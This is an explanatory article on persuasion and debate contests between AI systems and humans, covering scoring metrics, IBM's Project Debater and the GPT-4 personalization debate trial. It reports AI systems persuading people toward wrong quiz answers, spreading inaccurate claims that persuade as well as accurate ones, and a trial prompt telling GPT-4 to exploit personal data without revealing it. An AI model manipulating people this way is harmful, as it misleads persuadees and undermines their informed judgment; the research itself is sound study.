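# Contests of Persuasion and Debate between AI Systems and Humans

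## What a persuasion contest is and how it is scored

In a persuasion contest between AI and humans, an AI system and a person each try to change people's minds, and an audience or a team of researchers determines which did better. The AI system and the person are the persuaders, and anyone whose mind they try to change is a persuadee. IBM staged two early contests in June 2018 with a system built for debating. Most later contests use large language models, such as OpenAI's GPT-4 or Anthropic's Claude, which are trained on text and write replies to what they receive.

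*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) defines persuasion as a deliberate attempt to influence beliefs, attitudes or behavioral intentions through communication. An attempt can fail, so its success has to be measured. Debate has no clear winning condition like checkmate in chess. *An autonomous debating system* (Slonim, Bilu and colleagues, 2021), by the team behind IBM's debating machine, acknowledges that there is "no single agreed-upon metric" for deciding the winner. Researchers have used at least seven different metrics.

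### Three forms of contest

In an audience debate, both sides speak to the same listeners, who vote on the motion (the proposition under debate). Neither debater needs to convince the other. The standard example is the 2019 debate on preschool subsidies between IBM's Project Debater and champion debater Harish Natarajan.

In an opponent debate, the person being persuaded argues back. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) paired paid participants with either GPT-4 or another participant, gave each side a position to defend, and measured how far the humans moved toward their opponents' positions.

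In parallel conversations, the AI and the human persuaders talk separately to different persuadees about the same issues, and the researchers compare the average results. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran 18,978 conversations this way in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*.

A win in one form of contest is weak evidence about the others. In a debate before an audience, the audience hears a rebuttal to most of what it is told. In parallel conversations, only the persuadee answers the persuader, and the persuadee may know little about the subject. In an opponent debate, the persuadees spend several minutes building a case for their own side before they read the other side's, and this may well make them more convinced of their own position.

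### Votes and scales

The usual rule for scoring an audience debate comes from formats such as Intelligence Squared, an American series of public debates. Listeners vote for, against or undecided before and after the debate. Each side's gain is its share of the second vote minus its share of the first, and the side with the larger gain wins. Zhang, Kumar and colleagues (2016) studied 108 Intelligence Squared debates in *Conversational Flow in Oxford-style Debates*. On the motion "Millennials don't stand a chance", the side in favor gained 20 percentage points and the side against gained 5. In 30% of the debates, the two gains differed by fewer than 10 points.

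Counting gains instead of final votes only partly corrects for the audience's starting opinion. Before the preschool debate, 79% of the audience favored subsidies and 13% opposed them, so Project Debater, arguing in favor, could gain at most 21 points, while Natarajan, arguing against, could gain up to 87. If each had won over one in five of the people available to them, Natarajan would have gained about 17 points and Project Debater about 4, giving Natarajan a large win even though both were equally persuasive.

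The result of a debate also depends on the motion, so a single debate cannot show whether the winner argued better or had the stronger case. *Winning on the Merits* (2017) used Intelligence Squared transcripts to show that one side of a motion can have stronger topics to draw on, and that the strength of those topics helps to predict the winner even on new issues.

Most controlled trials ask each persuadee how much they agree with a statement before and after the contest, instead of holding a vote. The difference is the attitude shift. Hackenburg and colleagues averaged three questions on a scale from 0 to 100, while Salvi and colleagues used one question with answers from 1 to 5. When persuadees defend different sides, the scale must be reversed for some of them. Salvi and colleagues replaced an answer *A* with 6 − *A* for everyone who argued in favor of the motion, so that a higher number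 always meant closer to the opponent. If someone defending school uniforms drops from 4 to 3, their reversed score rises from 2 to 3, which counts as a one-point shift toward the opponent.

Scales also leave little room for people who already agree to move further, since a persuadee who starts at 95 can rise by only 5. Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI's lead over human persuaders was 8.7 points among persuadees with fairly low initial agreement (the 25th percentile) and 3.7 among those with fairly high agreement (the 75th), and they suggest that lack of room may partly explain the difference. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) avoids this problem by always assigning the persuader the side that the persuadee does not hold. The persuader argues in favor if the persuadee's first answer is 50 or below, and against if it is higher, so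 every persuadee has at least 50 points of room to move toward the persuader's side. The score is (after − before) × *s*, where *s* is 1 for a persuader arguing in favor and −1 for one arguing against. This design does not measure how well a persuader can strengthen an opinion people already have.

### Shift against a control group

People who answer the same question twice may answer differently even if nobody has tried to persuade them, because they reconsider, click carelessly, or guess what the researchers hope to see. Researchers use a control group to measure this drift. The most careful version is an active control, in which the group has the same kind of conversation but on a neutral subject and with no attempt to persuade. Hackenburg and colleagues had their control group chat with ChatGPT-4o about something non-political.

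In an invented example, three groups start with an average agreement of 50 on the 0–100 scale. The control group ends at 52, the group that talked to a human persuader at 58, and the group that talked to an AI at 63. The control group drifted by 2 points, so the human's effect is 8 − 2 = 6 percentage points and the AI's is 13 − 2 = 11. (A percentage point, or pp, is one unit on the 0–100 scale.) The AI's advantage is 5 pp, and it would be the same without the control group because the same drift is subtracted from both effects. The control group corrects the estimate of how persuasive each persuader was on its own.

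An average also does not show who moved. An average shift of 11 points can mean that everyone shifted by 11, or that one person in four shifted by 44 and the rest did not move.

### The odds ratio

Some trials report an odds ratio instead, and this is the score that readers are most likely to misunderstand. The odds of an outcome are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not. The odds ratio is the odds in one group divided by the odds in another:

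OR = [*p*₁ / (1 − *p*₁)] / [*p*₀ / (1 − *p*₀)]

Suppose that 100 people debate a human and 30 of them end up agreeing with their opponent, while another 100 debate an AI and 45 end up agreeing. The AI persuaded one and a half times as many people, a difference of 15 percentage points. The odds of agreement are 30/70, or 0.43, for the human and 45/55, or 0.82, for the AI, so the odds ratio is about 1.9. A newspaper could truthfully print that the AI raised the odds of agreement by 91%, but many readers would take this to mean that it persuaded nearly twice as many people.

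Odds ratios can be mistaken for ratios of probabilities, a problem well known in medicine. *Potential Misinterpretation of Treatment Effects Due to Use of Odds Ratios* describes a drug with which 85% of patients survive, compared with 70% on placebo. The odds ratio is 2.4, but patients on the drug are only 1.2 times as likely to survive. The two figures are nearly equal when an outcome is rare, but agreement after a debate seldom is. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* also warns that any purely relative measure can make a modest absolute difference look large.

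The GPT-4 debate trial is a good place to apply that warning. Because its answers ran from 1 to 5, Salvi and colleagues modeled the odds of ending above a given answer rather than at or below it, with a single ratio for all four cut-off points. The odds of higher agreement were 81.2% greater when the opponent was GPT-4 with personal data about the persuadee than when both debaters were human. A plain linear analysis of the same debates puts the difference at 0.36 points on the five-point scale. Even that figure needs unpacking. In the trial's working paper, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), in *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models*, reported that debates between humans moved people 0.22 points *away* from their opponents on average, and that GPT-4 with personal data moved them 0.14 points closer. So more than half of the gap came from humans losing ground.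 (A later correction, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Author Correction*, concerns the comparison between GPT-4 with and without personal data, and leaves the one with human debaters standing.)

### Advice, money and deltas

Three other scores count what persuadees do. The first is compliance with advice. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) gave people a quiz with two possible answers to each question while a persuader pushed them toward one. Compliance is the share of questions on which they chose the answer the persuader wanted. It was 67.5% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 59.9% with human persuaders. Compliance overstates persuasion because the persuader was pushing the correct answer half the time, and many quiz takers would have picked it anyway. The researchers therefore also had a group take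 the quiz alone.

Hackenburg and colleagues measured persuasion by donations, which are harder to elicit than polite answers. They gave each persuadee a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children, so an increase of one percentage point in the share donated is one extra penny per persuadee. An average gift of 20 pence can come from everyone giving a little or from a fifth of them giving everything, and the researchers reported the number of donors and the size of the gifts separately. They also describe the stakes as low, which seems right because the donors had only just received the money.

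*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), by several of the same researchers, found that shifts in attitude were uncorrelated with action. In its second study, a strategy built on information about the issue was among the best at changing attitudes and the worst at getting people to act.

The last score comes from r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change their mind. A user marks a comment that changed their view with a delta, and the University of Zurich's hidden experiment counted these deltas. (Zhang and colleagues use "delta" differently, to mean a side's gain in votes.) Nobody pays for a delta, which is an advantage. But a delta does not show how far the user's view moved, and the count misses readers who change their minds without saying so.

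### Ratings and fading effects

Some figures cited in this field measure how well a speaker or system argued, not whether anyone changed their mind. For their tests across 78 motions, Slonim and colleagues asked paid annotators to read speeches, imagine themselves in the audience, and say whether the speaker had performed decently. The team called the use of readers instead of a live audience a compromise. Part of the evidence in *A superpersuasive autonomous policy debating system* (Roush, 2025) is that expert debate coaches preferred the system's arguments and cases, which they could do without coming to believe them.

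The preschool debate had both kinds of score. According to VentureBeat (2019), more than 50% of the audience said the machine had enriched their knowledge, and about 20% said the same of Natarajan, who nevertheless won the vote.

Ratings probably carry some information about advertisements, but they are a poor way to decide who won an argument. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* describes an ongoing dispute over their value. Critics argue that a group can find a message persuasive whether or not it persuades, while a recent long-term experiment found that anti-vaping ads with higher ratings left people less inclined to vape much later.

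Even a real shift may not last, and nearly all these scores were taken minutes after the contest. Hackenburg and colleagues measured persuadees' attitudes again five to ten months later. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was not distinguishable from zero.

### Random assignment and preregistration

If persuadees could choose their partner, people who like chatbots would choose the chatbot, and their goodwill would be mistaken for the AI's skill. Assigning partners at random prevents this. The groups then differ at the start only by chance, and statisticians can calculate how much difference chance is likely to make. An audience debate has no equivalent safeguard because it has only one audience and one pair of speakers.

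The protection weakens when people drop out. Hackenburg and colleagues lost between 3.5% and 5% of matched persuadees in each study, and in the first two, dropout was lower in the AI and control groups. AI stayed ahead after they adjusted for selective dropout.

A persuasion contest can be scored in many ways, so a researcher who looks at the data before choosing a score can pick a flattering one. Preregistration prevents most of this by having researchers publicly file their hypotheses and analysis plan before they collect any data. Researchers still sometimes depart from their plans. Salvi and colleagues expanded one condition after filing, and they published the originally planned analysis alongside the new one. Hackenburg and colleagues preregistered all four of their experiments but not the follow-up months later, so the figures on how much the effects faded deserve a little less weight.

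Preregistration does not make studies comparable with one another. Hölbling and colleagues pooled seven studies published up to May 2025, whose measures ranged from quiz compliance to ratings of vaccine messages. They converted all the scores into standard deviations and found an average difference between AI and humans of 0.02, which is practically zero. This average is hard to interpret because about three-quarters of the variation between the results reflected real differences between studies, and several of the models were already old.

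### Persuasive is not the same as true

None of these scores is evidence about who was right. A motion like preschool subsidies has no answer key. Liu and colleagues used questions that did have one, and randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right or wrong answer on each question. Participants chose the answer Claude argued for on 88.6% of questions when it was right and 45.7% when it was wrong. Human persuaders succeeded on 35.4% of the questions where they argued for a wrong answer.

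Persuadees don't seem to notice false claims reliably. Hackenburg and colleagues checked the claims made in their conversations and found that inaccurate ones were about as closely tied to persuasion as accurate ones. The share of false claims had almost no relation to whether persuadees felt that their partner had made things up (a correlation of 0.05, where 1 would be a perfect match). Knowing the field doesn't seem to help much. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people who rated themselves more expert in physics, logic or probability started out with more accurate answers but were no better at resisting persuasion.

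## IBM's Project Debater: how it built its speeches and how it fared

IBM started work on Project Debater in 2012 to build a system that could debate a champion live. IBM's earlier machines had beaten the world chess champion in 1997 and the best players of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. In the debate, both sides would have 15 minutes to prepare after hearing the motion. Each side would then give an opening speech and a second speech of up to four minutes each, followed by a closing statement of up to two minutes.

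Project Debater built its speeches mostly by finding sentences that people had already written and putting them in order, whereas a current language model would write them word by word. Slonim and colleagues thought it implausible that a single neural network (a program that learns a task from examples) could handle a whole debate, so they divided the work among four modules. One mined arguments from newspapers, one stored general arguments, one prepared rebuttals, and one assembled the speeches.

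The motion "We should increase the use of telemedicine," which Project Debater argued for in 2018, shows how the system's parts work together. *Advances in Debating Technologies*, a tutorial by Slonim and four IBM colleagues (2021), uses the same motion to illustrate several of the steps.

### Mining the newspapers

Before any debate, the system split about 400 million newspaper and journal articles into some 10 billion sentences. It indexed each sentence by its words, the people and organizations it named, and the Wikipedia articles that matched its phrases. Because of the Wikipedia links, a search for "physical punishment" could also find a sentence about "physical discipline". An existing tool would have needed 22 days to link the whole archive, but IBM's own tool took 40 hours.

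Once it had the motion, the system searched for sentences structured like arguments. One type of query looked for a word such as "study", followed by "that", then the topic, then a word of praise or blame. Neural networks ranked the results by how likely they were to be relevant claims (short statements that take a side) or evidence (sentences that give some reason to believe a claim, such as a survey result or an expert's testimony).

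Evidence is hard to distinguish from information that is merely on topic. If the motion is that blood donation should be mandatory, a study finding that donors have fewer heart attacks is evidence, but a statistic that students give about 80% of a country's blood is not.

The system then had to work out which side each sentence supported. The tutorial breaks this judgment into three parts, each of which can be written as +1 or −1:

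side = (motion's attitude to its subject) × (claim's attitude to its subject) × (relation between the two subjects)

The relation is +1 if the subjects agree and −1 if they are opposites. The telemedicine motion favors telemedicine (+1). A claim that telemedicine is unpleasant for patients and doctors is negative (−1) about the same subject (+1), so the product is −1 and the claim belongs to the opposition. The relation matters for a motion like "We should embrace the free market". A claim that government intervention prevents monopolies is positive (+1), but its subject is the opposite of a free market (−1), so the product is again −1.

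The 2019 version put 95% of claims, 90% of expert testimony and 91% of study results on the correct side when it skipped the 10% of sentences with the lowest confidence scores. If errors were independent, a speech with ten study results would have a 61% chance of including at least one that helped the opponent (1 − 0.91¹⁰). The designers could reduce this risk by raising the confidence threshold, but the system would then have less material to use.

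### Arguments that people wrote in advance

A search for sentences about telemedicine will miss every argument that doesn't mention it. For example, a human debater might well say that people always distrust new technology, but that progress depends on it. The same argument would work for self-driving cars or genetic engineering.

IBM's team collected arguments on about 50 recurring themes, such as technology, the environment and black markets, in what it called the argument knowledge base. Each theme had claims for both sides, openings, quotations, jokes and replies, which people either wrote themselves or edited from text that software had extracted. A classifier matched each new motion to its themes. It matched a motion on telemedicine to technology, and the resulting speech opened by praising technology's part in human progress, with the system describing itself as "a prime example of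 its power".

The approach relies on the fact that debates are repetitive. The team checked 184 speeches by professional debaters who knew nothing of the themes, and 87% contained at least one stored claim from a matching theme. Matching a theme to a motion was difficult because motions with almost identical wording can call for different arguments. For example, the black-market argument applies to a ban on sex work but not to a ban on internet cookies.

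### Predicting the opponent

The system prepared its rebuttals before the opponent spoke. It drew claims the other side might make from the mined newspaper sentences, the argument store and, for a few motions, an online debate guide called iDebate. Each rebuttal consisted of a phrase to listen for, a restatement of the opponent's claim, and a reply. For telemedicine, one phrase was "degraded care", the restated claim was that remote care is worse than traditional care, and the reply was that comparative studies had found no link between telemedicine and patients' prognosis.

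During the debate, IBM's Watson software transcribed the opponent's speech, and another program divided the text into sentences. The system then checked which of the predicted claims the opponent had made and used the replies attached to them. If an argument was not among the predicted claims, the system could at best pick up on a common loaded word such as "harmful" and give a stock response.

Replies drawn from newspapers could also be weak because the system looked for evidence that mentioned the same concepts as the opponent's claim and took the opposite side, and such evidence does not necessarily refute the claim. The tutorial gives an example of a reply to the claim that telemedicine is unpleasant for patients and doctors. The reply cites a hospital mental health chief who says that patients, families and staff have had a positive experience. An opponent could reasonably answer that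 he is describing a service at his own hospital.

### Assembling the speech

The last module discarded arguments that were low-confidence, too long, too short or inappropriate, then removed near-duplicates and grouped the rest by subject. For a motion on banning trans fats, the tutorial shows sentences about depression and brain damage under mental health, and those about sperm and infertility under fertility. Each group became a paragraph introduced by its theme.

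Sentences taken from many articles don't read like one speech, so the team wrote 62 rephrasing procedures. One added a line explaining who an unfamiliar expert was. Another moved the speaker's name to the front of a long quotation, because listeners can't look ahead to see who is being quoted.

Project Debater arranged its speeches using a fixed template. The opening speech began with a greeting, a definition of the topic and a general framing from the argument store. After some principled arguments, Project Debater announced its themes and spent a paragraph on each. It finished with a summary, an answer to something the opponent would probably say, and a closing line. In its speech on telemedicine, it predicted that the other side would worry about reliability and told the audience not to be afraid.

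Slonim and colleagues counted the words that each type of content contributed to the speeches on 78 motions:

| Type of content | Share of words | Where the wording came from |
|---|---|---|
| Mined arguments | 41.8% | Newspaper and journal sentences, with some rephrasing |
| Argument store | 27.0% | Texts that people wrote or edited for the system |
| Canned text | 17.6% | Fixed phrases for any debate |
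| Rebuttal | 11.3% | A mixture of the stored and mined texts |
| Restatements of the opponent's claims | 2.4% | The same mixture |

They point out that canned text made up less than 18% of the output and credit the rest to more advanced components. This describes the software fairly but understates how much people contributed. People also built the argument store, which together with the canned text supplied 44.6% of the words. The system's own achievement was choosing and arranging material in 15 minutes, on a motion its designers had not prepared it for.

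### Tests on 78 motions

The team wanted to test the system on many subjects, and no other automatic system could take part in a full debate, so they compared only opening speeches. Each motion had up to nine speeches. Fifteen experienced crowd workers read each speech without knowing its origin and rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed that it was a good opening speech for supporting the topic.

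Two of the speeches came from human experts. The rivals included a summarization program and GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, which the team had trained further on about 2,000 human debate speeches. Others combined arguments that people had written, or arguments that Project Debater had found and people had then checked. Project Debater scored higher than all of these rivals and fairly close to the human experts, though the gap between it and the experts was statistically significant. Its advantage probably owed a lot to framing and organization, since it also beat the speeches made from checked arguments.

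A second test covered rebuttal. Twenty crowd workers per motion read an opening speech by Project Debater, an opposing speech by a human expert, and Project Debater's second speech. They rated whether the first speaker had given a decent performance. The average rating was at least 4 on 50 of the 78 motions (64%) and above the neutral score of 3 on 75.

This evidence is weaker than it seems. The human expert's speech was a reply to a different person's opening, so the two sides were not really answering each other. The researchers compared the system only with deliberately poor controls, such as a second speech on the wrong motion, and no human debater took the same test. A "decent performance" is also a modest standard.

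The team examined the system's errors on a separate set of 36 motions. It made small mistakes on nearly all of them, such as including an argument for the wrong side, an off-topic remark, or a sentence that made no sense without its original context. Larger mistakes affected whole speeches. The system brought arguments about livestock into a speech on increasing the use of artificial insemination. In a speech on ending subsidies for athletes, it kept returning to athletes' health problems and only partly addressed the subsidies.

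Slonim's tutorial describes some of the system's mistakes. The routine that could usefully suggest adoption as an alternative to surrogacy also offered global cooling as a "welcome alternative" to global warming, and homicide as an alternative to suicide. In another case, the system missed the sarcasm in a reference to university "scientists."

The clearest difference between good and bad performances was length. The system's speeches averaged a total of 1,496 words per motion on the 12 best motions and 793 on the 11 worst. *Strategic Planning and Rationalizing on Trees Make LLMs Better Debaters* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) allows about 130 words a minute when planning speeches for a later system. At that pace, 793 words fill only about six of the ten minutes allowed. Speeches ran short because the system used a sentence only if it passed several strict confidence tests, and too few sentences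 passed on subjects that newspapers rarely covered.

### Two debates in June 2018

IBM first showed Project Debater to journalists and guests in June 2018. Noa Ovadia, Israel's 2016 national debate champion, opposed subsidies for space exploration. According to IBM Research's *AI learns the art of debate*, the system argued that exploration advances science and inspires young people, and Ovadia replied that the money had better uses, including research on Earth. In the second debate, Dan Zafrir, another Israeli expert, opposed telemedicine. According to the World Economic Forum's *This AI has been debating real humans* (2018), the system accused an opponent during the event of getting his facts wrong, apparently with some justification.

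The Cutter Consortium reported that Ovadia won her debate and Project Debater won the other. The audience thought the humans were the better speakers in both. Scientific American's *An IBM AI Debates Humans* describes Project Debater's loss as almost a tie.

Little can be concluded from either result. An IBM researcher told TNW (2019) that the audience was a group of 50, so each person's vote counted for two percentage points. The Cutter Consortium noted that many of them were IBM researchers who wanted the system to win. In the humans' favor, VentureBeat reported that they had practiced against the system beforehand. Harish Natarajan had not done so when he debated it the following year.

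### Natarajan and the preschool debate

The public debut took place in San Francisco on 11 February 2019, before an audience of 700 to 800. Natarajan had won the European title in 2012 and been a grand finalist at the 2016 world universities championship. The motion was "We should subsidize preschool". It was not in the system's training data, but according to the tutorial, the team selected it from its test motions after assessing the chances of "a meaningful debate". That choice probably helped the system a good deal, since it did badly on thinly covered subjects.

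Project Debater greeted Natarajan with a joke about his never having debated a machine. IBM had scripted the joke and told the audience so. The system argued that preschool helps poor children, improves their later schooling and reduces crime, citing bodies such as the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. It also made a moral appeal, quoted by MPR News (2019), asking whether its opponents would prefer to have poor people begging on their doorsteps.

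Natarajan didn't dispute that preschool can be good for children. He argued that the money could do more for the disadvantaged elsewhere, that the subsidy was a political handout to the middle class, and that some families would still be "priced out". These arguments were hard to answer for a system that relied on evidence about its topic, because more studies showing that preschool works do not answer the objection that something else would work better.

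Natarajan won the vote, with opposition to the motion rising from 13% to 30%, according to Synced's *IBM AI Debater Vs Human Champ* (2019). VentureBeat called the result an apparent draw, saying that 17% of the audience against the motion and 17% of the audience in favor had changed their minds. Those figures are almost certainly the changes in the two totals, with opposition rising by 17 points and support falling by 17, from 79% to 62%. If they were shares of the whole audience, 17% could not have left a side that started with only 13%. If they were shares of each side, Natarajan would have lost about 2 points and gained about 13, which is not a draw.

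Natarajan also had far more people left to convert. If each debater had converted 23% of those not already on their side, opposition would still have risen to 30%, and support would have fallen to about 66%. Support actually fell a little further, which suggests that Natarajan was the more persuasive speaker, but by much less than the headline figures imply. Drutman (2022) found that popular positions tend to lose support in Intelligence Squared debates, though much less on economic and political questions like this one.

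Accounts also differ on who taught the audience more. Government Technology named Natarajan, but it probably mixed up the names, because the same sentence adds that "it argued that preschool should be subsidized", which was the machine's side. VentureBeat, Synced and Arnaiz, in *AI takes on debate champion in first public debate*, all report that the poll favored Project Debater. Synced puts the machine's share at almost 60%.

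Slonim said on stage that the system could pinpoint relevant material, but its rhetorical skills were not at Natarajan's level. Chris Reed, a computer scientist at the University of Dundee who was in the audience and did not work on the project, told Scientific American that the system was "far from perfect" on stage but also a "tour de force of innovative engineering".

### Both sides at the Cambridge Union

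After the debate, Natarajan said that the system could be very powerful combined with a human. IBM tried something like this at the Cambridge Union, a student debating society, on 21 November 2019. The motion was that AI would bring more harm than good, and Project Debater opened for both sides. Two people on each team then took over, with Natarajan on the team defending AI.

For the Cambridge Union debate, the system drew its arguments from more than 1,100 short comments that the public had submitted through a website, instead of from newspapers. Kahn (2019) reports in *IBM Showcases A.I. That Can Parse Arguments In Cambridge Union Debate* that the system sorted 570 of them as supporting the motion and 511 as opposing it. It reduced each set to five themes and filtered out obscenities that some people had submitted in the hope of hearing them read aloud. It still repeated an earlier mistake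 at least once, presenting an argument about bias as a point in AI's favor.

Mitchell (2021), in *Debating with Robots*, studied the transcript to see how the human speakers used this material. He counted 17 references to Project Debater, only six of which addressed a specific argument it had made. In the rest, the speakers remarked on its presence on stage or used it as an example of AI in general. He found its points rather thin and suggests that the small text box on IBM's website may partly explain this.

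Mitchell also reports that the system's jokes impressed several people in the audience. Slonim explained that the system chose them from a bank of prepared comments and tried to use them at the right moment, sometimes without success.

The side defending AI won with 52.1% of the vote according to Kahn, or 51% in the account Mitchell cites. Project Debater had spoken for both teams, so neither figure measures its persuasiveness. By then, IBM was more interested in selling the technology to companies and governments that wanted to summarize what customers, employees or citizens thought.

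### Outside AI's "comfort zone"

In their 2021 paper, Slonim and colleagues argued that chess, Go and *Jeopardy!* were in AI's "comfort zone" and that debate was not. They gave four reasons. Games have a clear winner, so a program can learn by playing and being rewarded for wins. Their moves are well defined, and a program can often calculate how good each one is. A program may win a game with tactics that no human understands, whereas a debater has to make arguments an audience can follow. Finally, game-playing systems could often learn from huge collections of past games, and no comparable collection of debates existed.

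Later language models removed the need to assemble millions of debates as training data, because a model trained on general text learns enough about arguing to produce a speech on request. *Debatable Intelligence* (Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues, 2025), co-written by Slonim, revisited the speeches from IBM's tests. GPT-4.1 wrote new speeches on the same motions from a short instruction, and five language models acting as judges all rated these above the human experts' speeches. GPT-2, even with extra training on debates, had scored below Project Debater.

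No people rated the GPT-4.1 speeches, so the comparison depends on the judges. The judges had ranked the older speeches in roughly the same order as human readers did, and had been harsher than humans on machine-written text, so a simple bias toward such text is unlikely. They may still have given high ratings to a style that people would find bland.

The lack of a clear winner is still a problem. Wang and colleagues wrote in 2025 that debate offers no objective reward for a program to learn from. Language models can act as judges, but they can miss basic failures. *DS@GT ARC at Touché* (2026) describes a debating system based on GPT-4.1 that argued for its opponent's side in one exchange. Human annotators failed the reply on all four criteria, while six leading language models passed it on all four. A program that learned from those judges would have received full marks for arguing the wrong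 side, an error that IBM's engineers had worked for years to prevent.

Researchers have made some progress on valuing individual moves. Before a debate, Wang and colleagues' system, TreeDebater, builds a tree of possible arguments, counterarguments and replies. Trained models score how strongly each one supports its side or attacks the other. The system then marks down an argument according to the best available answer to it:

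strength = own score − γ × (strength of the best counterargument)

Here γ is a discount for the chance that the opponent won't use that answer. In an invented example with γ at 0.5, an argument that scores 0.8 but has a counterargument that scores 0.6 has a strength of 0.5. An argument that scores 0.7 and whose best counterargument scores 0.2 has a strength of 0.6, so it is the better choice. Chess programs look ahead in much the same way, but the rules of chess settle what a checkmate is worth, while every number here is a model's estimate. The method seems to help, as human evaluators of full debates preferred TreeDebater 3.5 times as often as an earlier system built on the same language model.

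Debating requires getting an audience to follow the argument, and no technical advance could remove that requirement. But it may constrain a machine less than Slonim and colleagues assumed. Listeners have to understand an argument for it to persuade them, but they don't have to understand why the speaker chose it or notice what the speaker left out.

The four reasons Slonim and colleagues gave for why the methods that won at chess and Go would not work for debate have held up fairly well. They were less useful for predicting how long humans would stay ahead. Their presumption that debate was "not readily amenable to a single end-to-end solution" has held up worst, because large language models are close to being that solution. In 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues found these models more persuasive than champion debaters.

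## Whether personal information about the opponent helps the AI

Project Debater gave the same speech to everyone in the room, but a language model can write a different argument for each persuadee, based on facts such as age or political affiliation. Researchers call this personalization, or microtargeting when the purpose is political. Personalization is older than language models, but it used to take a lot of work. Software could already infer people's traits from their Facebook likes or card spending, but people still had to write the messages to match (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024, *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*). Language models can now write these messages. Researchers disagree about whether personalization makes the models more persuasive.

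### The GPT-4 debate trial

The best-known evidence that personal information helps the AI comes from Salvi and colleagues, who held 600 debates with 900 participants. Half of the debates were between two participants, and half were between a participant and GPT-4. In both kinds, the opponent either had personal information about the participant or did not. The motion came from one of three groups of ten topics, on which people's opinions were weak, moderate or strong. Each of the 12 combinations of these conditions had 50 debates.

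The team started with 60 topics and had crowd workers rate them. It dropped the ten with the most lopsided opinions and the 20 that seemed hardest to debate. It had already excluded questions that call for research, such as whether human activity is the main cause of climate change.

Participants, all American adults, first filled in a survey on their gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Every five minutes, the platform randomly assigned an opponent, a topic and a side to each participant who was ready. Participants had one minute to rate their agreement with the motion before they learned which side they would defend. They then had four minutes for an opening argument, three for a rebuttal and three for a conclusion. Afterward they rated their agreement again and guessed whether their opponent was human, and the researchers then told them the answer.

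GPT-4 received the topic, its side and, after the opening, its opponent's latest argument. It could write only one or two sentences per stage. In the personalized condition, the prompt also listed the six facts, with political orientation marked as important. The prompt told GPT-4 to use the facts to choose arguments that would persuade this particular opponent, without mentioning them or revealing that it had them. Human debaters in this condition saw the same facts about their opponents, but had no extra time to read them or think about how to use them.

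The researchers compared each condition with ordinary debates between two humans. As before, higher agreement means closer to the opponent's side:

| Opponent | Change in the odds of higher agreement | Statistically significant? | OR / (1 + OR) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with personal data | +81.2% | Yes | 64.4% |
| GPT-4 without personal data | +21.9% | No | 54.9% |
| Human with personal data | −15.7% | No | 45.7% |

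The estimates are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for GPT-4 with personal data runs from +26.0% to +160.7%. For GPT-4 without it, Salvi and colleagues' working paper gives an interval from about −17% to +77% around a nearly identical estimate, so plain GPT-4 could have been somewhat worse than the human debaters or much better.

### What "64.4% of the time" means

The last column of the table explains the published abstract's statement that GPT-4 with personal data was more persuasive 64.4% of the time when AI and humans were not equally persuasive. The 64.4% is the odds ratio converted into a probability: 1.812 / (1 + 1.812) = 0.644.

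The conversion is easiest to see with only two outcomes, agreeing with the opponent or not. Pick one person who debated the AI and another who debated a human, and ignore the pair if both agree or neither does. If *p*₁ is the chance of agreeing after debating the AI and *p*₀ the chance after debating a human, the AI's share of the remaining pairs is

*p*₁(1 − *p*₀) / [*p*₁(1 − *p*₀) + *p*₀(1 − *p*₁)] = OR / (1 + OR)

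Suppose, as in the earlier invented example, that 45% of people agree after debating an AI and 30% after debating a human. Only the person who debated the AI agrees in 0.45 × 0.70 = 31.5% of pairs, and only the person who debated the human agrees in 0.30 × 0.55 = 16.5%. The other 52% are ties, where both people agree or neither does. The AI therefore wins 31.5 / 48, or 65.6%, of the untied pairs, but less than a third of all pairs.

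The formula is only approximate with five possible answers instead of two, but the 64.4% still leaves out ties, which are probably common on such a short scale. The figure also compares people who took part in different debates, so it isn't the share of debates that GPT-4 won. A human debater who pushed someone away from the position being argued counts as losing to GPT-4 even if GPT-4's persuadee didn't move at all.

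### Weak points in the trial

The headline figure of 81.2% combines the effect of replacing a human persuader with an AI and the effect of giving the persuader personal data. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (October 2026) overlooks this when it cites the 81.2% as the gain over a persuader without personal data, and as proof of a consensus that personalization is decisive. The gain from personal data alone is the ratio between the results for GPT-4 with and without the data, 1.812 / 1.219 = 1.49, or 49% higher odds.

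The evidence for this smaller gain is weak. The working paper reports p = 0.04, meaning that if personal data made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least this large about one time in 25. The researchers' 2026 correction concerns this same comparison, which is another reason not to rely on it.

The persuasive effect was also small. Participants hardened their views in every condition except debates against GPT-4 with personal data, where they shifted 0.14 points toward GPT-4's position. The working paper gives a standard deviation of 1.18 for that shift. Over 150 debates, this makes the standard error about 0.10, so the true average shift could easily have been zero.

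Assigning sides at random creates two further problems. First, people who have to defend a view they reject may argue it badly, which would make GPT-4 look more persuasive by comparison. The researchers found no significant sign of this in the debates between humans (p = 0.18). Second, some participants agreed with their opponent from the start, a problem the researchers don't discuss. If someone who mildly favors school uniforms has to argue against them and ends up strongly in favor, this counts as persuasion by the opponent. Part of the measured effect may therefore be people becoming surer of what they already thought.

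The effect was weaker on topics where people hold strong views, as one would expect, but the grouping of topics was rough. It relied on 20 crowd workers per topic, and the working paper lists abortion and the death penalty as weak-opinion topics and school uniforms as a strong-opinion topic. The groups also matched poorly with how strongly the participants felt.

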